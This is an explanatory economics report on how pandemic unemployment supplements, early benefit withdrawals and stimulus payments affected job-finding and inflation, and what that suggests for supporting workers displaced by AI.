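The pandemic offers less evidence about homeowners than about renters, who were more likely to receive UI. The bank-account study also doesn't count mortgage payments as spending. If displaced professionals used their benefits mainly to pay their mortgages and keep their homes, their measured MPC would be low even though the money was preventing serious hardship.

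Many homeowners could also postpone mortgage payments in 2020, which made it easier to get by on a reduced income. Postponement suits someone who expects to return to the same salary, because the missed payments still come due. An analyst displaced by automation whose next job pays half as much may have to sell the house anyway, and would need benefits that last long enough to avoid a rushed sale.

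## Did higher benefits keep people out of work?

Higher benefits kept some people out of work, but far fewer than the pandemic did. By the best estimates, the $600 and $300 supplements accounted for about 5 percent of the jobs missing in 2020 and early 2021. Ending benefits altogether, as many states did in summer 2021, had a larger effect on employment, though most people who lost their benefits still had no job by early September.

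### What economists expected

Someone who gets more money while unemployed can be choosier about jobs and gains less by taking one. With the $600 supplement, the restaurant worker in the earlier example would have lost $350 a week by going back to work.

Economists measure the response with the *duration elasticity*, the percentage rise in time spent unemployed for each one percent rise in benefits. If the elasticity is 0.1, doubling benefits lengthens unemployment by about 10 percent, for example from 20 weeks to 22. At 0.5, the median pre-pandemic estimate, doubling benefits would lengthen it from 20 weeks to about 30.

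*Spending and Job Search Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits* (Ganong, Greig and colleagues, 2021) reports that more than half of the people receiving the $600 supplement went back to work before it ended, many of them to their old employers. A standard model of job search, set up to match pre-pandemic behavior, predicts that almost nobody would have taken a new job while the supplement lasted.

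### When the supplements started and stopped

In their later study of Chase accounts, Ganong and colleagues could see when people stopped receiving benefits and began receiving paychecks. They focused on people who found new employers, because claimants who refuse to return to an old job can lose their benefits. The share of claimants finding a new job each week had fallen by four percentage points about a month before the $600 supplement began, so something else caused most of the drop.

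One method was to compare the two weeks before each policy change with the four weeks after it. The weekly share finding a new job rose by 0.76 percentage points when the $600 ended and fell by 0.59 points when the $300 began. To check that this was not chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for 30 dates without a policy change and found no movement as large.

That method would give the wrong answer if something else affected hiring in the same weeks, so the researchers also compared workers with each other. The flat $600 supplement added 300 percent to a $200 benefit but only 120 percent to a $500 one. When the supplement ended, job-finding rose most among people whose benefits fell by the largest percentage, as would be expected if the money had discouraged work.

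| Supplement | Elasticity from before-and-after comparison | Elasticity from comparing workers |
|---|---|---|
| $600 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| $300 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

The estimates in the right-hand column may be higher because they measure how individuals respond. If one claimant passes up a job and another takes it, total employment doesn't change.

All four elasticities are well below 0.5. In the researchers' model, the $600 supplement reduced employment by an average of 0.6 percent while it lasted, and the $300 supplement by 0.4 percent. These figures leave out any jobs that the extra spending created. According to the 2021 version of the study, the $600 supplement would have raised employment overall if each $453,000 of extra spending created at least one job. Earlier research put the cost of creating a job at $25,000 to $125,000. The later estimates of the effects on job search and spending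 are both somewhat larger, so the comparison still favors the supplement.

### The states that stopped early

In June 2021, 22 states withdrew from some or all of the federal programs, about three months before the programs were due to end. Researchers could then compare unemployed people in those states with similar people elsewhere.

Coombs, Dube and colleagues (2022) continued the eight-week Earnin study described earlier in *Early Withdrawal of Pandemic Unemployment Insurance*, with 16,253 users who were receiving benefits in April. By early September, the withdrawal had reduced the share receiving benefits by 36.3 percentage points and raised the share with a job by 6.8 points, or about one additional worker for every five people who lost benefits. The average user lost $2,529 in benefits and earned an extra $292, or 12 cents for each dollar lost. The Labor Department's research clearinghouse,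 CLEAR, rates the evidence as moderate in *Early Withdrawal of Pandemic Unemployment Insurance* (2026) because, although the study was well done, states chose whether to withdraw, so other differences between them may have contributed to the results.

Holzer, Hubbard and Strain (2021), in *Did Pandemic Unemployment Benefits Reduce Employment?*, found a much larger effect. They compared 18 states that ended both the supplement and Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) in June with 24 states and the District of Columbia, which kept both. Their data came from the Current Population Survey, which interviews the same households for several months in a row.

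| Unemployed people aged 25 to 54 with a job one month later | February to June 2021 | July and August 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| States that ended both programs | 22.4% | 35.8% |
| States that kept both programs | 21.0% | 20.3% |

After adjusting for COVID cases, public health restrictions and workers' age and education, Holzer and colleagues estimate that withdrawing benefits early raised the monthly job-finding rate by 14 percentage points, or about two-thirds. The gap between states shrank in September, when the other states lost the programs too, as one would expect if benefits had caused it. The journal version, *Did pandemic unemployment benefits increase unemployment?* (Holzer, Hubbard and Strain, 2024), used a wider range of methods and found a similar increase.

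Even this large response implies a modest national effect. Holzer and colleagues estimate that the US unemployment rate would have been about 0.3 percentage points lower in July and August if every state had ended both programs in June. They compare this with a Census survey from that September, in which 5 million people were at home with children who were not in school or day care, 4 million were ill with COVID symptoms or caring for someone who was, and 3 million were staying away from work because they feared the virus. Ending the programs also reduced the share of households with no difficulty paying their bills by a little over 2 percentage points.

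### Why the estimates differ

The two studies measure different things, but that difference should make the estimate from Coombs and colleagues the larger one. Holzer and colleagues report the share of unemployed people who find work in a single month, while Coombs and colleagues report the share of a fixed group who have a job by a certain date. If 35 percent of unemployed people found work each month instead of 21 percent, the share who had found a job after two months would be 20 percentage points higher, but Coombs and colleagues found a difference of 6.8 points.

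The workers in the Earnin data and the Current Population Survey also differ. Earnin's users have little access to credit, so losing benefits should have put more pressure on them than on other claimants. But they had all been on benefits since at least April, more than half of them since 2020, and people who have been out of work that long tend to find jobs slowly. The Current Population Survey also includes people who had just lost their jobs.

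The survey estimate depends on how researchers treat people who appear to be unemployed one month, employed the next and unemployed again the month after. Holzer and colleagues followed the common practice of treating the middle answer as a mistake. Without that correction, their estimate falls from 14 points to 12 for people aged 25 to 54, and from 13 points to 8 for everyone aged 16 to 64. Arindrajit Dube, one of the researchers on the app study, analyzed the same survey through July using the app study's states and found that job-finding rose by about 25 percent, well short of two-thirds.

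Employers' reports also point to a small effect. *Unemployment Insurance Withdrawal* (Albert, Lofton and colleagues, 2022), a letter from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, found that monthly hiring in the states that cut benefits rose by about 0.2 percent of employment relative to the other states. Employers normally hire 4 to 5 percent of their workforce each month. The letter found no clear difference in job openings or unemployment.

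These figures are hard to reconcile with a 14-point jump in job-finding. With about 5 percent of the labor force unemployed, 14 more hires for every 100 unemployed people would raise monthly hiring by roughly 0.7 percent of employment, more than three times the increase employers reported. Either the 14-point estimate is too high, or many claimants took jobs that would otherwise have gone to someone else, such as a teenager looking for summer work. Either way, total employment rose by less than the survey estimate suggests.

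### Smaller benefits or none at all

The states that withdrew took $300 a week from people on regular unemployment insurance (UI) and, at the same time, cut off everyone on PUA or the extra weeks of federal benefits. About two-thirds of claimants lost all their benefits. The two changes raise separate questions about how much benefits should pay and how long they should last.

In an earlier version of *Early Withdrawal of Pandemic Unemployment Insurance*, Coombs, Dube and colleagues (2021) separated the two by looking at when people had lost their jobs.

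| Month of job loss | What most people lost | Increase in job-finding |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 or earlier | All benefits | 23% |
| March or April 2021 | The $300, and any extra weeks later | 11% |
| May 2021 | The $300 | 2% |

The last figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The groups are small, and someone who lost a job in May was much more likely to find another quickly in any case. Still, the pattern suggests that running out of benefits sent people back to work more than losing the $300 did.

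Holzer and colleagues attribute more of the effect to the supplement. Alaska, Florida and Ohio ended the $300 supplement in June but kept PUA. The job-finding rate there rose by 8 percentage points, compared with 14 points where both programs ended. An estimate from three states is weak evidence, and the researchers found no such effect among people without a college degree. The bank-account evidence on the $300 supplement covers far more workers and shows a small effect.

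A government could therefore raise weekly benefits for a limited time without much effect on job search. When benefits end matters more, partly because people with no income may have to take whatever job they can find. Ending benefits also causes hardship. Most of the people who lost all their benefits in June 2021 were still without a paycheck at the end of the summer.

### Fewer applications, but no fewer openings

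Benefits can affect how hard people search for work without changing how many get hired. Marinescu, Skandalis and Zhao (2021), in *The Impact of the Federal Pandemic Unemployment Compensation on Job Search*, measured job search using applications and postings on Glassdoor from March to July 2020. They divided the country into narrow job markets by state, occupation, industry and pay, and compared markets where the $600 supplement raised benefits by different percentages.

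A 10 percent rise in benefits reduced applications by 3.6 percent, but employers posted just as many openings. Jobs were so scarce that most employers still had plenty of applicants. Across the job site, openings were 26 percent below their early 2020 level, while applications were 4 percent above theirs. When one person applied for fewer jobs, other applicants had a better chance of being hired.

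The effect was about the same in occupations that people could do from home. This matters for AI because it suggests that fear of infection at work was not the main reason people applied for fewer jobs, and because many of the office jobs exposed to AI can be done from home. The effect was smaller in markets where temporary layoffs were common, presumably because people expecting to be recalled were applying for few jobs anyway. Workers displaced by AI would not expect to be recalled, so higher benefits might reduce their applications by more.

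The Hiring Lab at Indeed, another job site, found that job searches rose modestly and briefly in states that announced in 2021 that they would end benefits early.

### The dispute over the Child Tax Credit

Under the old Child Tax Credit rules, parents could get a larger credit by taking a job. Congress removed that reward for work in 2021 when it extended the full credit to parents with no earnings. Corinth, Meyer and two co-authors predicted that year that making such a change permanent would lead about 1.5 million parents to stop working. Ananat, Glasner and two co-authors then studied the monthly payments and found no significant change in parents' employment.

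Both could be right. Few parents would give up a job for payments due to stop after six months, so the 2021 experience cannot settle what a permanent credit would do. The credit also discourages work differently from UI. Parents on UI lose the benefit when they take a job, while parents receiving the 2021 credit kept it unless their family's income was high. A universal payment, like the credit, reduces people's need to work but isn't withdrawn when they take a job.

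### Why the supplements had so little effect

To explain the low elasticity, Ganong and colleagues started from the pre-pandemic figure of 0.5 and changed one condition at a time until they reached their model's figure for the $600 supplement.

| Condition added | Duration elasticity | Likely to recur? |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lasting increase in a normal job market | 0.5 | |
| The increase lasts only four months | 0.4 | Yes, if aid is brief |
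| Jobs are scarce | 0.25 | Yes, in most recessions |
| Many workers return to their old employer | 0.18 | No |
| People respond less to benefits each week | 0.07 | Probably not |

A four-month supplement does little to prolong unemployment for people who would have been out of work for a year anyway, because it cannot slow their search after it ends. The percentage increase in time out of work is also smaller when jobs are scarce. Suppose a supplement halves a worker's chance of finding a job for one month. If the chance was 50 percent a month, average unemployment rises from 2 months to 2.5, or by 25 percent. If it was 5 percent, the average rises from 20 months to 20.5, or by 2.5 percent. The supplement adds half a month in both cases, but that is a smaller share of the time the worker needs support when the job market is weak.

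These two conditions account for a little over half of the fall from 0.5 to 0.07. The rest came from circumstances specific to the pandemic. Recalls to a former employer normally make up about 20 percent of exits from UI, but they reached 75 percent in May 2020 and were still nearly half in October. Benefits have little influence on when an employer reopens and recalls its workers.

The last step, and the hardest to explain, is that the supplements slowed job-finding less than earlier research would suggest, even while they were being paid. The researchers found no consistent differences by age, by whether people had children or by their chance of recall. They suspect that health risks, masks and difficult customers made new jobs unattractive whatever the level of benefits, but they have no direct evidence. In the 2021 version of the study, they warned that benefits could discourage work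 more once hiring recovered and recalls became less common.

### Aid that lasts for years

A worker whose occupation is shrinking may need support for much longer than four months, which removes one of the two conditions that should recur. A simple formula shows how much this matters:

duration elasticity = weekly response × share of people who would have found work while the extra money lasted

The weekly response is the percentage fall in a person's chance of finding a job in a given week for each one percent rise in benefits. The table uses the pre-pandemic value of 0.5 and assumes a person's chance of finding work stays the same over time. The formula is accurate only for fairly small changes in benefits, but its results are close to the 0.4 and 0.25 in the previous table.

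| Average time to find work | Extra benefits for 4 months | For 12 months | For 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months (normal job market) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 months (weak job market) | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| 24 months (change of occupation) | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

For people who take an average of two years to find work, the elasticity of time out of work to a two-year benefit increase would be about 0.32, more than four times the figure for the $600 supplement. Raising their benefits by half for that long would add roughly 16 percent to their time out of work, or almost four months. A four-month supplement would have hardly any effect on the same people, but it would run out long before most of them found a job.

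The 0.32 figure may be too high for workers who retrain. Benefits cannot make a nine-month course take longer, and they may help people finish it. If training places are the bottleneck, as in Levy Yeyati's model, someone who delays also frees a place for the next person in the queue. The 0.5 figure comes from studies of ordinary job seekers, so nobody knows how well it describes people changing occupation.

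Lower pay in the new job has the opposite effect, because it shrinks the gain from returning to work. With the $600 supplement, the financial analyst who used to earn $2,500 a week would receive $1,100 in benefits, and would gain $1,400 a week by returning to a similar job. If the only jobs available paid half as much, the gain would be $150. A benefit can therefore be generous relative to what a displaced worker can now earn, even if it is modest compared with their old salary. Wage insurance, which temporarily tops up the lower wage, is one way to increase the gain from taking such a job.

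### How people search as benefits run out

Limiting how long benefits last would put pressure on people to search for work. The University of Copenhagen's *Unemployment Insurance and Job Search Behavior* summarizes a 2021 study by Marinescu and Skandalis of how people respond to that pressure. The study followed more than 400,000 unemployed workers, some of whom were entitled to 12 to 24 months of benefits. To isolate the effect of benefits, it compared the workers who had them with those who had none, and accounted for the most employable people leaving unemployment first.

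By the time their benefits ran out, people were sending at least 50 percent more job applications than a year earlier, and they kept up that rate afterwards. Longer benefits delayed this increase, but they also let people wait for better jobs, so some of the extra time out of work had value.

The wages people were looking for changed much less. They fell by at least 2.4 percent over the year before benefits ended, which is $24 on a weekly wage of $1,000. Time out of work reduced them by 1.5 percent a year regardless of benefits. A worker whose skills have lost half their market value would need to lower their target far more, and an approaching cutoff date seems unlikely to make them do so. A short time limit might mainly lead people to send more applications for the kinds of jobs that are disappearing.

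It is also unclear whether Americans would search harder before a cutoff. Ganong and colleagues saw no rise in job-finding before the $600 supplement ended, while Marinescu and colleagues found that the supplement's effect on applications weakened between May and July 2020, as if people were preparing for it to end. Perhaps people applied for more jobs but could not get them. Many may also have expected Congress to renew the money. A worker whose benefits end on a fixed personal date has less reason to expect an extension.

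### When jobs are scarce

In a theory developed by economists Camille Landais, Pascal Michaillat and Emmanuel Saez, when benefits should rise depends on labor market *tightness*, the number of job openings per application or unit of search effort. If jobs are scarce, one person's extra effort mostly takes a job from someone else, so discouraging search does little damage, but if employers are short of workers, the same loss of effort leaves jobs unfilled.

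In the theory, higher benefits bring an additional gain to society when tightness, the number of job openings per application, is too low and benefits increase it. Marinescu and colleagues conclude that both conditions held for the $600 supplement. It reduced applications without reducing openings, at a time when there were 31 percent fewer openings per application than in early 2020. Tightness had returned to its pre-pandemic level by June and July, but they argue that it would still have been too low without the supplement.

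A fast automation shock may not make jobs scarce everywhere. With national unemployment at 4.0 percent, as in November 2026, the theory gives little reason to raise everyone's benefits, even if openings for bookkeepers have collapsed. If hospitals and builders are hiring, bookkeepers' search for jobs there is valuable, and generous long-term benefits could delay their move, even if only bookkeepers receive them. The case for higher benefits is stronger if AI also reduces openings in the occupations bookkeepers could realistically enter. An agency applying the theory would therefore have to track openings in those occupations as well as in the one that is shrinking.

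## How much did the payments add to inflation?

Pandemic support probably added 2 to 3 percentage points to US inflation by the end of 2021. Most estimates cover all the government's extra spending, so the share due to unemployment benefits and stimulus checks is less certain. A program for workers displaced by AI could be far smaller, and it might pay out while output was rising rather than falling. Shortages of energy and housing could still push up prices.

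### Too much demand for too few goods

Extra money does not raise prices much if businesses have spare capacity, because they can sell more. In 2021 they often lacked that capacity. Many services had closed or felt unsafe, so people bought goods instead, and manufacturers and shipping companies could not expand quickly enough to meet the demand.

De Soyres, Santacreu and Young (2022), in *Fiscal policy and excess inflation during Covid-19*, looked for this pattern across countries. They used smartphone location data to measure how much people moved around each quarter, then tested whether consumption and factory output changed differently where governments had spent more. In those countries, purchases of goods fell less during lockdowns and rose more when people went out again, with the largest effect in the United States. Factory output was no higher, and there was no clear effect on consumer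 spending on services.

The type of support also mattered. Hale, Leer and Nechio (2023), in *Fiscal Policy Design and Inflation*, studied ten large economies and found small effects on inflation within five weeks of a government announcing support. The effects were larger and faster when the support included cash transfers, and twice as large when consumer confidence was rising. The third US stimulus check, a cash transfer, went out in March 2021, just as the economy was reopening.

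### The argument over the American Rescue Plan

The third check was part of the American Rescue Plan, a $1.9 trillion package that President Biden signed that month. It followed $2.2 trillion in March 2020 and another $900 billion in December. Measured against the size of the economy, the three laws cost about four and a half times as much as the 2009 stimulus law, according to Bernanke and Blanchard (2023), in *What Caused the U.S. Pandemic-Era Inflation?*

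Economists argued in early 2021 about whether the plan was too big for the *output gap*, the difference between what the economy was producing and what it could normally produce. Government spending that fills the gap puts idle workers and equipment back to work. Once the gap has closed, more spending mainly raises prices.

The CBO put the output gap at $380 billion for the rest of 2021 and nearly $700 billion through 2023. By these figures, the American Rescue Plan would probably close the gap two to three times over, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *How Much Would the American Rescue Plan Overshoot the Output Gap?* The economist Paul Krugman estimated a larger gap of $950 billion, according to The Business Standard's *The American Rescue Plan*. That was half the plan's total cost but roughly equal to its income support. Former Treasury Secretary Larry Summers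 said wages and salaries were about $30 billion a month below their pre-pandemic forecast, while the plan's income support would come to about $150 billion a month.

The Fiscal Times reported that Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, thought $1 trillion was about right. Summers was willing to support a package as large as Biden's if it went to long-term needs, but doubted that the Federal Reserve could bring down a surge in inflation without causing a recession.

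The Economic Policy Institute's *The Biden relief and recovery proposal spends the right amount* argued that official estimates of the gap were too low and that the plan should be compared with the whole shortfall over the next couple of years. The institute considered it an advantage that households would save part of the money and spend it gradually. Other economists pointed out that low unemployment had done little to raise inflation for decades.

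The critics were right that inflation would rise, though it rose more than they had predicted, from under 2 percent before the pandemic to 9 percent in June 2022. They were less accurate about the cause. They had expected a shortage of workers to push up wages, and higher wages to push up prices. Blanchard, one of the critics, later concluded with former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke that this process had contributed little to inflation at first.

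### Energy, food and shortages

Bernanke and Blanchard built a model with four equations, for wages, prices, and short-run and long-run inflation expectations. Prices depend on wages and other costs. Wages depend on expected inflation, the number of job openings per unemployed worker, and how far workers manage to make up for earlier price rises. The two economists estimated most of the model on data from before the pandemic. They then fed in what had happened to energy prices, food prices, job openings and shortages, measuring shortages by how often people searched Google for the word "shortage".

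In the model, inflation would have stayed at around 2 percent or slightly higher without these shocks. Shortages were the main source of inflation in spring 2021, and energy prices explain much of the rise in late 2021 and early 2022. The tight job market added little until later, but its effects last longer. In the model, a jump in energy prices adds to inflation for about one quarter, while a lasting increase in job openings per unemployed worker adds 0.7 percentage points after six quarters and 1 point after twelve.

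Government payments could still have added a lot to inflation, because the model doesn't measure their effect separately. If a family used its stimulus check to buy a car when cars were scarce, the resulting price rise would count as an effect of the shortage. Bernanke and Blanchard say that strong demand contributed to the shortages and to higher commodity prices.

### Estimates of the effect of government support

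In *Why Is U.S. Inflation Higher than in Other Countries?*, Jordà, Liu and colleagues (2022) at the San Francisco Fed compared the United States with nine other rich countries. Households' disposable income, meaning income after taxes and transfers, rose much more in the United States than in the other countries, and so did inflation. The economists divided the countries into those with generous support and those with less. They estimated how inflation had responded to disposable income above its earlier trend, then calculated what US inflation would have been if support had been as modest as in the second group.

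Researchers estimated that without the support, core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, would have been about 3 percentage points lower in the last quarter of 2021. The estimate is very uncertain because the pandemic had provided so little data, and it is near the top of the range found in similar studies. The researchers also warn that prices might have started falling without the support.

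De Soyres and colleagues took each country's inflation at the end of 2021, subtracted its 2015–2019 average, and related the difference to how far government spending had risen above trend. They estimate that domestic support added about 2.5 percentage points to inflation in the United States and 1.8 points in the euro area, and that American demand for imports added about 0.5 points in Britain. The US figure could be too high. Countries hit hardest by the pandemic may have both spent more and rebounded more strongly, in which case some of the inflation attributed to government spending came from the rebound.

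*Quantifying the Inflationary Impact of Fiscal Stimulus under Supply Constraints* (di Giovanni, Kalemli-Özcan and colleagues, 2023) uses a model of 66 industries that buy from one another and may be short of workers. The paper runs the model for December 2019 to June 2022, once with total demand as it was and once with all government spending taken out. Demand accounted for about two-thirds of the inflation in the model, and government spending for at least half of that, or at least a third of the total. Prices in the model rose 8.5 to 9.3 percent more than their earlier trend, so a third is about 3 percentage points over two and a half years.

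*Are Fiscal Transfers Inflationary?* (Arias, Rubio-Ramírez and Shin, 2026) is the most useful study for judging income support because it covers only government benefits paid to people, including unemployment benefits, stimulus checks and Social Security. It uses a statistical model, estimated on quarterly data from 1953 to 2019, to separate unexpected increases in benefits from the usual increase in a recession. The unexpected increases raised the price level by roughly 5 percent by the end of 2021, and most of that effect lasted through 2024. Supply problems raised prices more than these increases did.

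| Study | What it covers | Estimated effect in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Jordà and colleagues | Household income, compared with less generous countries | About 3 points on core inflation, end of 2021 |
| De Soyres and colleagues | All government spending above trend | About 2.5 points on inflation, end of 2021 |
| Di Giovanni and colleagues | All government spending | At least a third of inflation above trend, December 2019 to June 2022 |
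| Arias and colleagues | Unexpected increases in benefits to people | Price level about 5 percent higher, end of 2021 |
| Bernanke and Blanchard | Energy, food, shortages and job openings | No separate estimate for government support |

### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates differ partly because some measure inflation, the rate at which prices rise, and others measure the price level, or how high prices are. A price level 5 percent higher, spread over 2020 and 2021, means about 2.5 percentage points of extra inflation a year, which is close to the estimates from the two cross-country comparisons.

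The split between supply and demand also depends on how a study classifies a price rise. In the industry model, two-thirds of inflation comes from demand, while in Bernanke and Blanchard's model, energy, food and shortages dominate. The same rise in car prices can be classified as an effect of demand in one model and of a shortage in the other.

Not all studies find that the payments raised inflation. A Bank of Canada working paper, *Does Unconventional Monetary and Fiscal Policy Contribute to the COVID Inflation Surge* (2024), used several methods, including comparisons between US regions, and found no effect from either government support or the Federal Reserve's emergency measures. It argues that the measures also reduced inflation on the supply side, which offset the effect of the extra demand. Inflation also rose in many countries that gave households much less than the United States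 did. *Pandemic and War Inflation*, by Lipińska, Martínez García and Schwartzman, traces the worldwide surge to the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

The payments probably added something to inflation, because purchases of goods rose most where support was largest, while production did not. But the estimates of 2.5 and 3 points are probably near the upper limit, as the researchers who produced them acknowledge. The 5 percent estimate also needs caution, because the same model implies that unexpected benefits raised output per person by more than 20 percent at one point in 2021. That seems too much, given that households spent only part of the money within a few months. Dynan and Wilcox (2026), who reviewed a series of studies for the Peterson Institute for International Economics, attribute the surge to "an unusual confluence of shocks and policy responses", which makes it difficult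 to measure each cause's share precisely.

### The share due to unemployment benefits and checks

Annual spending by all levels of government rose by $2.4 trillion between 2019 and 2021, according to Arias and colleagues. Most of the increase, $1.5 trillion or 6.9 percent of GDP, was in benefits paid to people. Subsidies, which went mostly to businesses, rose by $553 billion, and government purchases rose by $423 billion.

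UI, stimulus checks and the advance Child Tax Credit totaled about $1 trillion in 2021, or roughly two-thirds of the $1.5 trillion. If every dollar of benefits had the same effect on prices, these three programs would account for about 3 of the 5 percentage points.

None of these studies separates the effect of UI from that of the checks. Unemployed people spent their money faster, which suggests that UI had a larger effect per dollar. But benefits partly replaced lost wages, while most checks went to people who still had their pay. UI spending was also highest in 2020, when demand was weak, while the largest round of checks arrived as demand was recovering. The 2021 checks therefore probably added more to inflation than the 2020 unemployment benefits, although the $600 supplement also left many households with savings they could spend later.

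### If AI raises output while wages fall

In 2020 the government replaced lost income while the economy was producing less, and most claimants got more than they had lost while the $600 supplement lasted. AI, by contrast, could displace workers without reducing output. Suppose a company replaces its financial analysts, who each earn $2,500 a week, with software that does the same work. If each analyst then gets $1,100 a week in benefits, they can afford less than before, but the company still produces as much and keeps whatever part of their pay it does not spend on the software.

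The money the company saves goes to its owners, who tend to be wealthy and to save more of their income. Dynan and colleagues warn that this could leave demand below what the economy can produce for years, not only in recessions. In their scenario of major permanent displacement, GDP is 9 percent higher after a decade than it would be without AI, but owners of capital receive all the extra income. Payments to displaced workers would then help businesses sell goods they could already make.

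Displaced workers looking for jobs would also hold down wages, so inflation from a tight labor market, which Bernanke and Blanchard found to be the most persistent kind, would be less likely.

How long a program lasts also affects inflation. *Fiscal Stimulus with Supply Constraints* sets out a model in which government spending raises inflation most when it is large but temporary, or when businesses are short of parts. Longer-lasting spending can encourage businesses to invest, and its effect on inflation fades. Support for displaced workers would probably be smaller and last longer than the $600 supplement and the checks, which were large and brief.

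Paying fewer people should limit inflation too. The Roosevelt Institute's *How Should Progressives Respond to the Next Recession?* (Khan, 2025) argues that helping displaced fossil fuel workers could be less inflationary than broad stimulus because the group is small. The same reasoning applies to people displaced by AI, provided there are not too many.

### What could still push up prices

The AI boom itself adds to demand. Data centers need equipment, electricity and construction workers long before they make other businesses more productive. Dynan and colleagues note that continuing investment in computing and energy could push up interest rates. Shareholders may also spend more as soon as AI raises share prices, even if the extra output is years away.

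Energy is a particular risk because it affects the cost of many other things. Bernanke and Blanchard estimate that a 10 percent rise in the price of energy relative to other goods eventually raises the overall price level by about 1 percent. Data centers mainly affect the price of electricity, which is only part of energy, so a 10 percent rise in electricity prices would add less.

Housing supply is also slow to grow, and software does little to speed up construction. The US building industry is short at least 500,000 workers, according to projections Khan cites, and the shortage could get worse if data centers compete with home builders for electricians. Payments that let displaced workers stay in expensive cities would keep rents higher than if those workers had to leave, although preventing forced moves is one purpose of the payments.

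The inflation risk would be greatest if job losses came before the gains in productivity. Companies might cut staff expecting AI to do the work, then find that it could not do all of it. Output would fall along with employment, as in 2020, and government payments would add to demand while there was less to buy.

### How the Federal Reserve responds

The effect of transfers on prices depends heavily on interest rates. The Federal Reserve cut its main rate to almost zero in March 2020 and did not begin raising it until March 2022. Arias and colleagues used their model to simulate the recession of 2007 to 2009 with transfers as large as those of the pandemic. Prices rose less in the simulation than they had in the pandemic because interest rates rose much more. However, higher rates also make transfers less effective at supporting output.

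Sumner similarly argues in *Fiscal shocks, inflation and the Lucas Critique* that even if the 2020 and 2021 stimulus was inflationary, the same program might not be today, because the Federal Reserve has seen what went wrong.

The Federal Reserve might have less room to help displaced workers than it had in 2020. Prices rose 3.7 percent over the year to November 2026, compared with the Fed's 2 percent target. If inflation were still that high when layoffs began, cutting interest rates to support employment would risk pushing inflation higher.

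### What $600 a week would cost

Paying 2 million displaced workers $600 a week for a year would cost about $62 billion (2,000,000 × $600 × 52), or about 0.2 percent of the roughly $32 trillion US GDP. In 2020, unemployment insurance and stimulus checks cost $847 billion, or about 4 percent of that year's GDP. The payments to displaced workers would be about one-twentieth as large relative to the economy.

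The table extends the calculation to two larger groups, the 10 million workers who lose their jobs in the major displacement scenario and the 15 million displaced in the peak year of Levy Yeyati's fast path.

| Payments | People paid | Cost in one year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 a week | 2 million | $62 billion | 0.2% |
| $600 a week | 10 million | $312 billion | 1.0% |
| $600 a week | 15 million | $468 billion | 1.5% |
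| UI and stimulus checks in 2020 | Most US households | $847 billion | 4.0% |

These costs are for the $600 alone and do not include regular unemployment benefits.

Arias and colleagues found that benefits rose by 6.9 percent of GDP, and that the unexpected part, about half of the increase at its peaks, raised prices by about 5 percent. If the effect on prices is proportional to the amount paid, payments worth 0.2 percent of GDP would raise the price level by roughly 0.1 to 0.3 percent, depending on whether the 5 percent is compared with all of the extra benefits or only the unexpected half. Payments to 15 million people would raise it by roughly 1 to 2 percent.

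Even these figures are probably too high for an AI shock in which output keeps growing, because they assume supply is as limited as it was in the pandemic. They could be too low if energy and housing were very scarce.

Who gets the money matters more than the weekly amount. The third round of stimulus checks cost about $410 billion, enough to pay 2 million displaced workers $600 a week for more than six years.

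### Debt and interest rates

Federal debt held by the public is 101 percent of GDP in 2026, and the CBO projects that it will reach 175 percent in 30 years. Borrowing $62 billion for one year would add only 0.2 percentage points to that ratio. A program for 15 million people would add about 1.5 points a year, and more if it also extended regular benefits.

If the average interest rate on federal debt rose by one percentage point, the government would eventually pay more than $300 billion a year in additional interest, five times the cost of a small program that paid 2 million people. A mistake that led investors to expect persistent inflation could therefore cost more than the aid itself.

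Faster growth would help limit debt, but perhaps not as much as the projections suggest. In the major displacement scenario of Dynan and colleagues, debt would still be about 126 percent of GDP after 30 years, 49 points lower than projected but well above today's level. Most of the improvement in their simplest growth scenario comes from government spending growing more slowly than the economy, but Congress has usually let much of that spending grow with GDP.

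The size of the improvement also depends on who receives the gains from AI. Dynan and colleagues assume that owners of capital would pay about 15 percent of their extra income in federal tax, compared with the 25.9 percent average for the top fifth of households. If high-paid workers shared the gains, the ratio of debt to GDP after 30 years would be 94 percentage points lower than projected, instead of 49, and lower than it is now.

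## Should aid preserve the job or support the worker?

Paying employers to keep their staff makes most sense when the work will soon return. By official estimates, Britain's furlough scheme saved around 4 million jobs, and most of the workers were still employed after the subsidy ended. If AI has taken over a job for good, the same subsidy mainly delays the worker's move to another one. The case for temporarily spreading shorter hours across a workforce is better.

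### What each scheme paid for

In a job-retention scheme, the employer applies for the money and passes it on through the payroll, so workers do not have to claim anything themselves.

Britain's furlough scheme, which covered 80 percent of pay up to a cap, initially required employees to stop work completely. From July 2020, they could return part-time while the employer claimed for the hours they did not work. HM Treasury and HMRC's *The Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme final evaluation* (2023) shows that the employer's share of furlough pay grew over time. A fully furloughed employee who normally earned £28,000 a year received at least £1,867 a month throughout. The government paid all of this at first, but by August 2021 the employer was paying £467 of it.

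In Germany's *short-time work* scheme, a company that loses business cuts its employees' hours instead of dismissing some of them, and the state replaces part of the pay they lose. At the basic rate of 60 percent, someone whose hours fell by half kept about 80 percent of their usual income. Countries with such schemes generally require employers to be in economic difficulty, according to Giupponi, Landais and Lapeyre (2021), in *Should We Insure Workers or Jobs During Recessions?*

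Australia's flat payment, JobKeeper, covered every eligible employee, including those still working. Most employers qualified if their turnover had fallen by 30 percent or they expected it to. The flat rate gave about 11 percent of recipients more than they had earned before, so the later phases paid less to people who worked under 20 hours a week. These details come from the Australian Government's *Independent Evaluation of the JobKeeper Payment Final Report* (2023).

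The US Paycheck Protection Program used forgivable loans instead. According to *The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program* (Autor, Cho and colleagues, 2022), most firms with fewer than 500 employees could borrow up to ten weeks of payroll costs, capped at $10 million. To have the loan forgiven in full, a firm had to spend all of it on approved costs, including at least 60 percent on payroll. It also had to maintain its staffing and keep wages at no less than 75 percent of their earlier level for between 8 and 24 weeks. The program made generous exceptions, including for firms that restored their staffing by the end of 2020. By late 2021, borrowers had applied for forgiveness on 94 percent of the 2020 loans, and the government had approved virtually every application.

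### How many jobs the schemes saved

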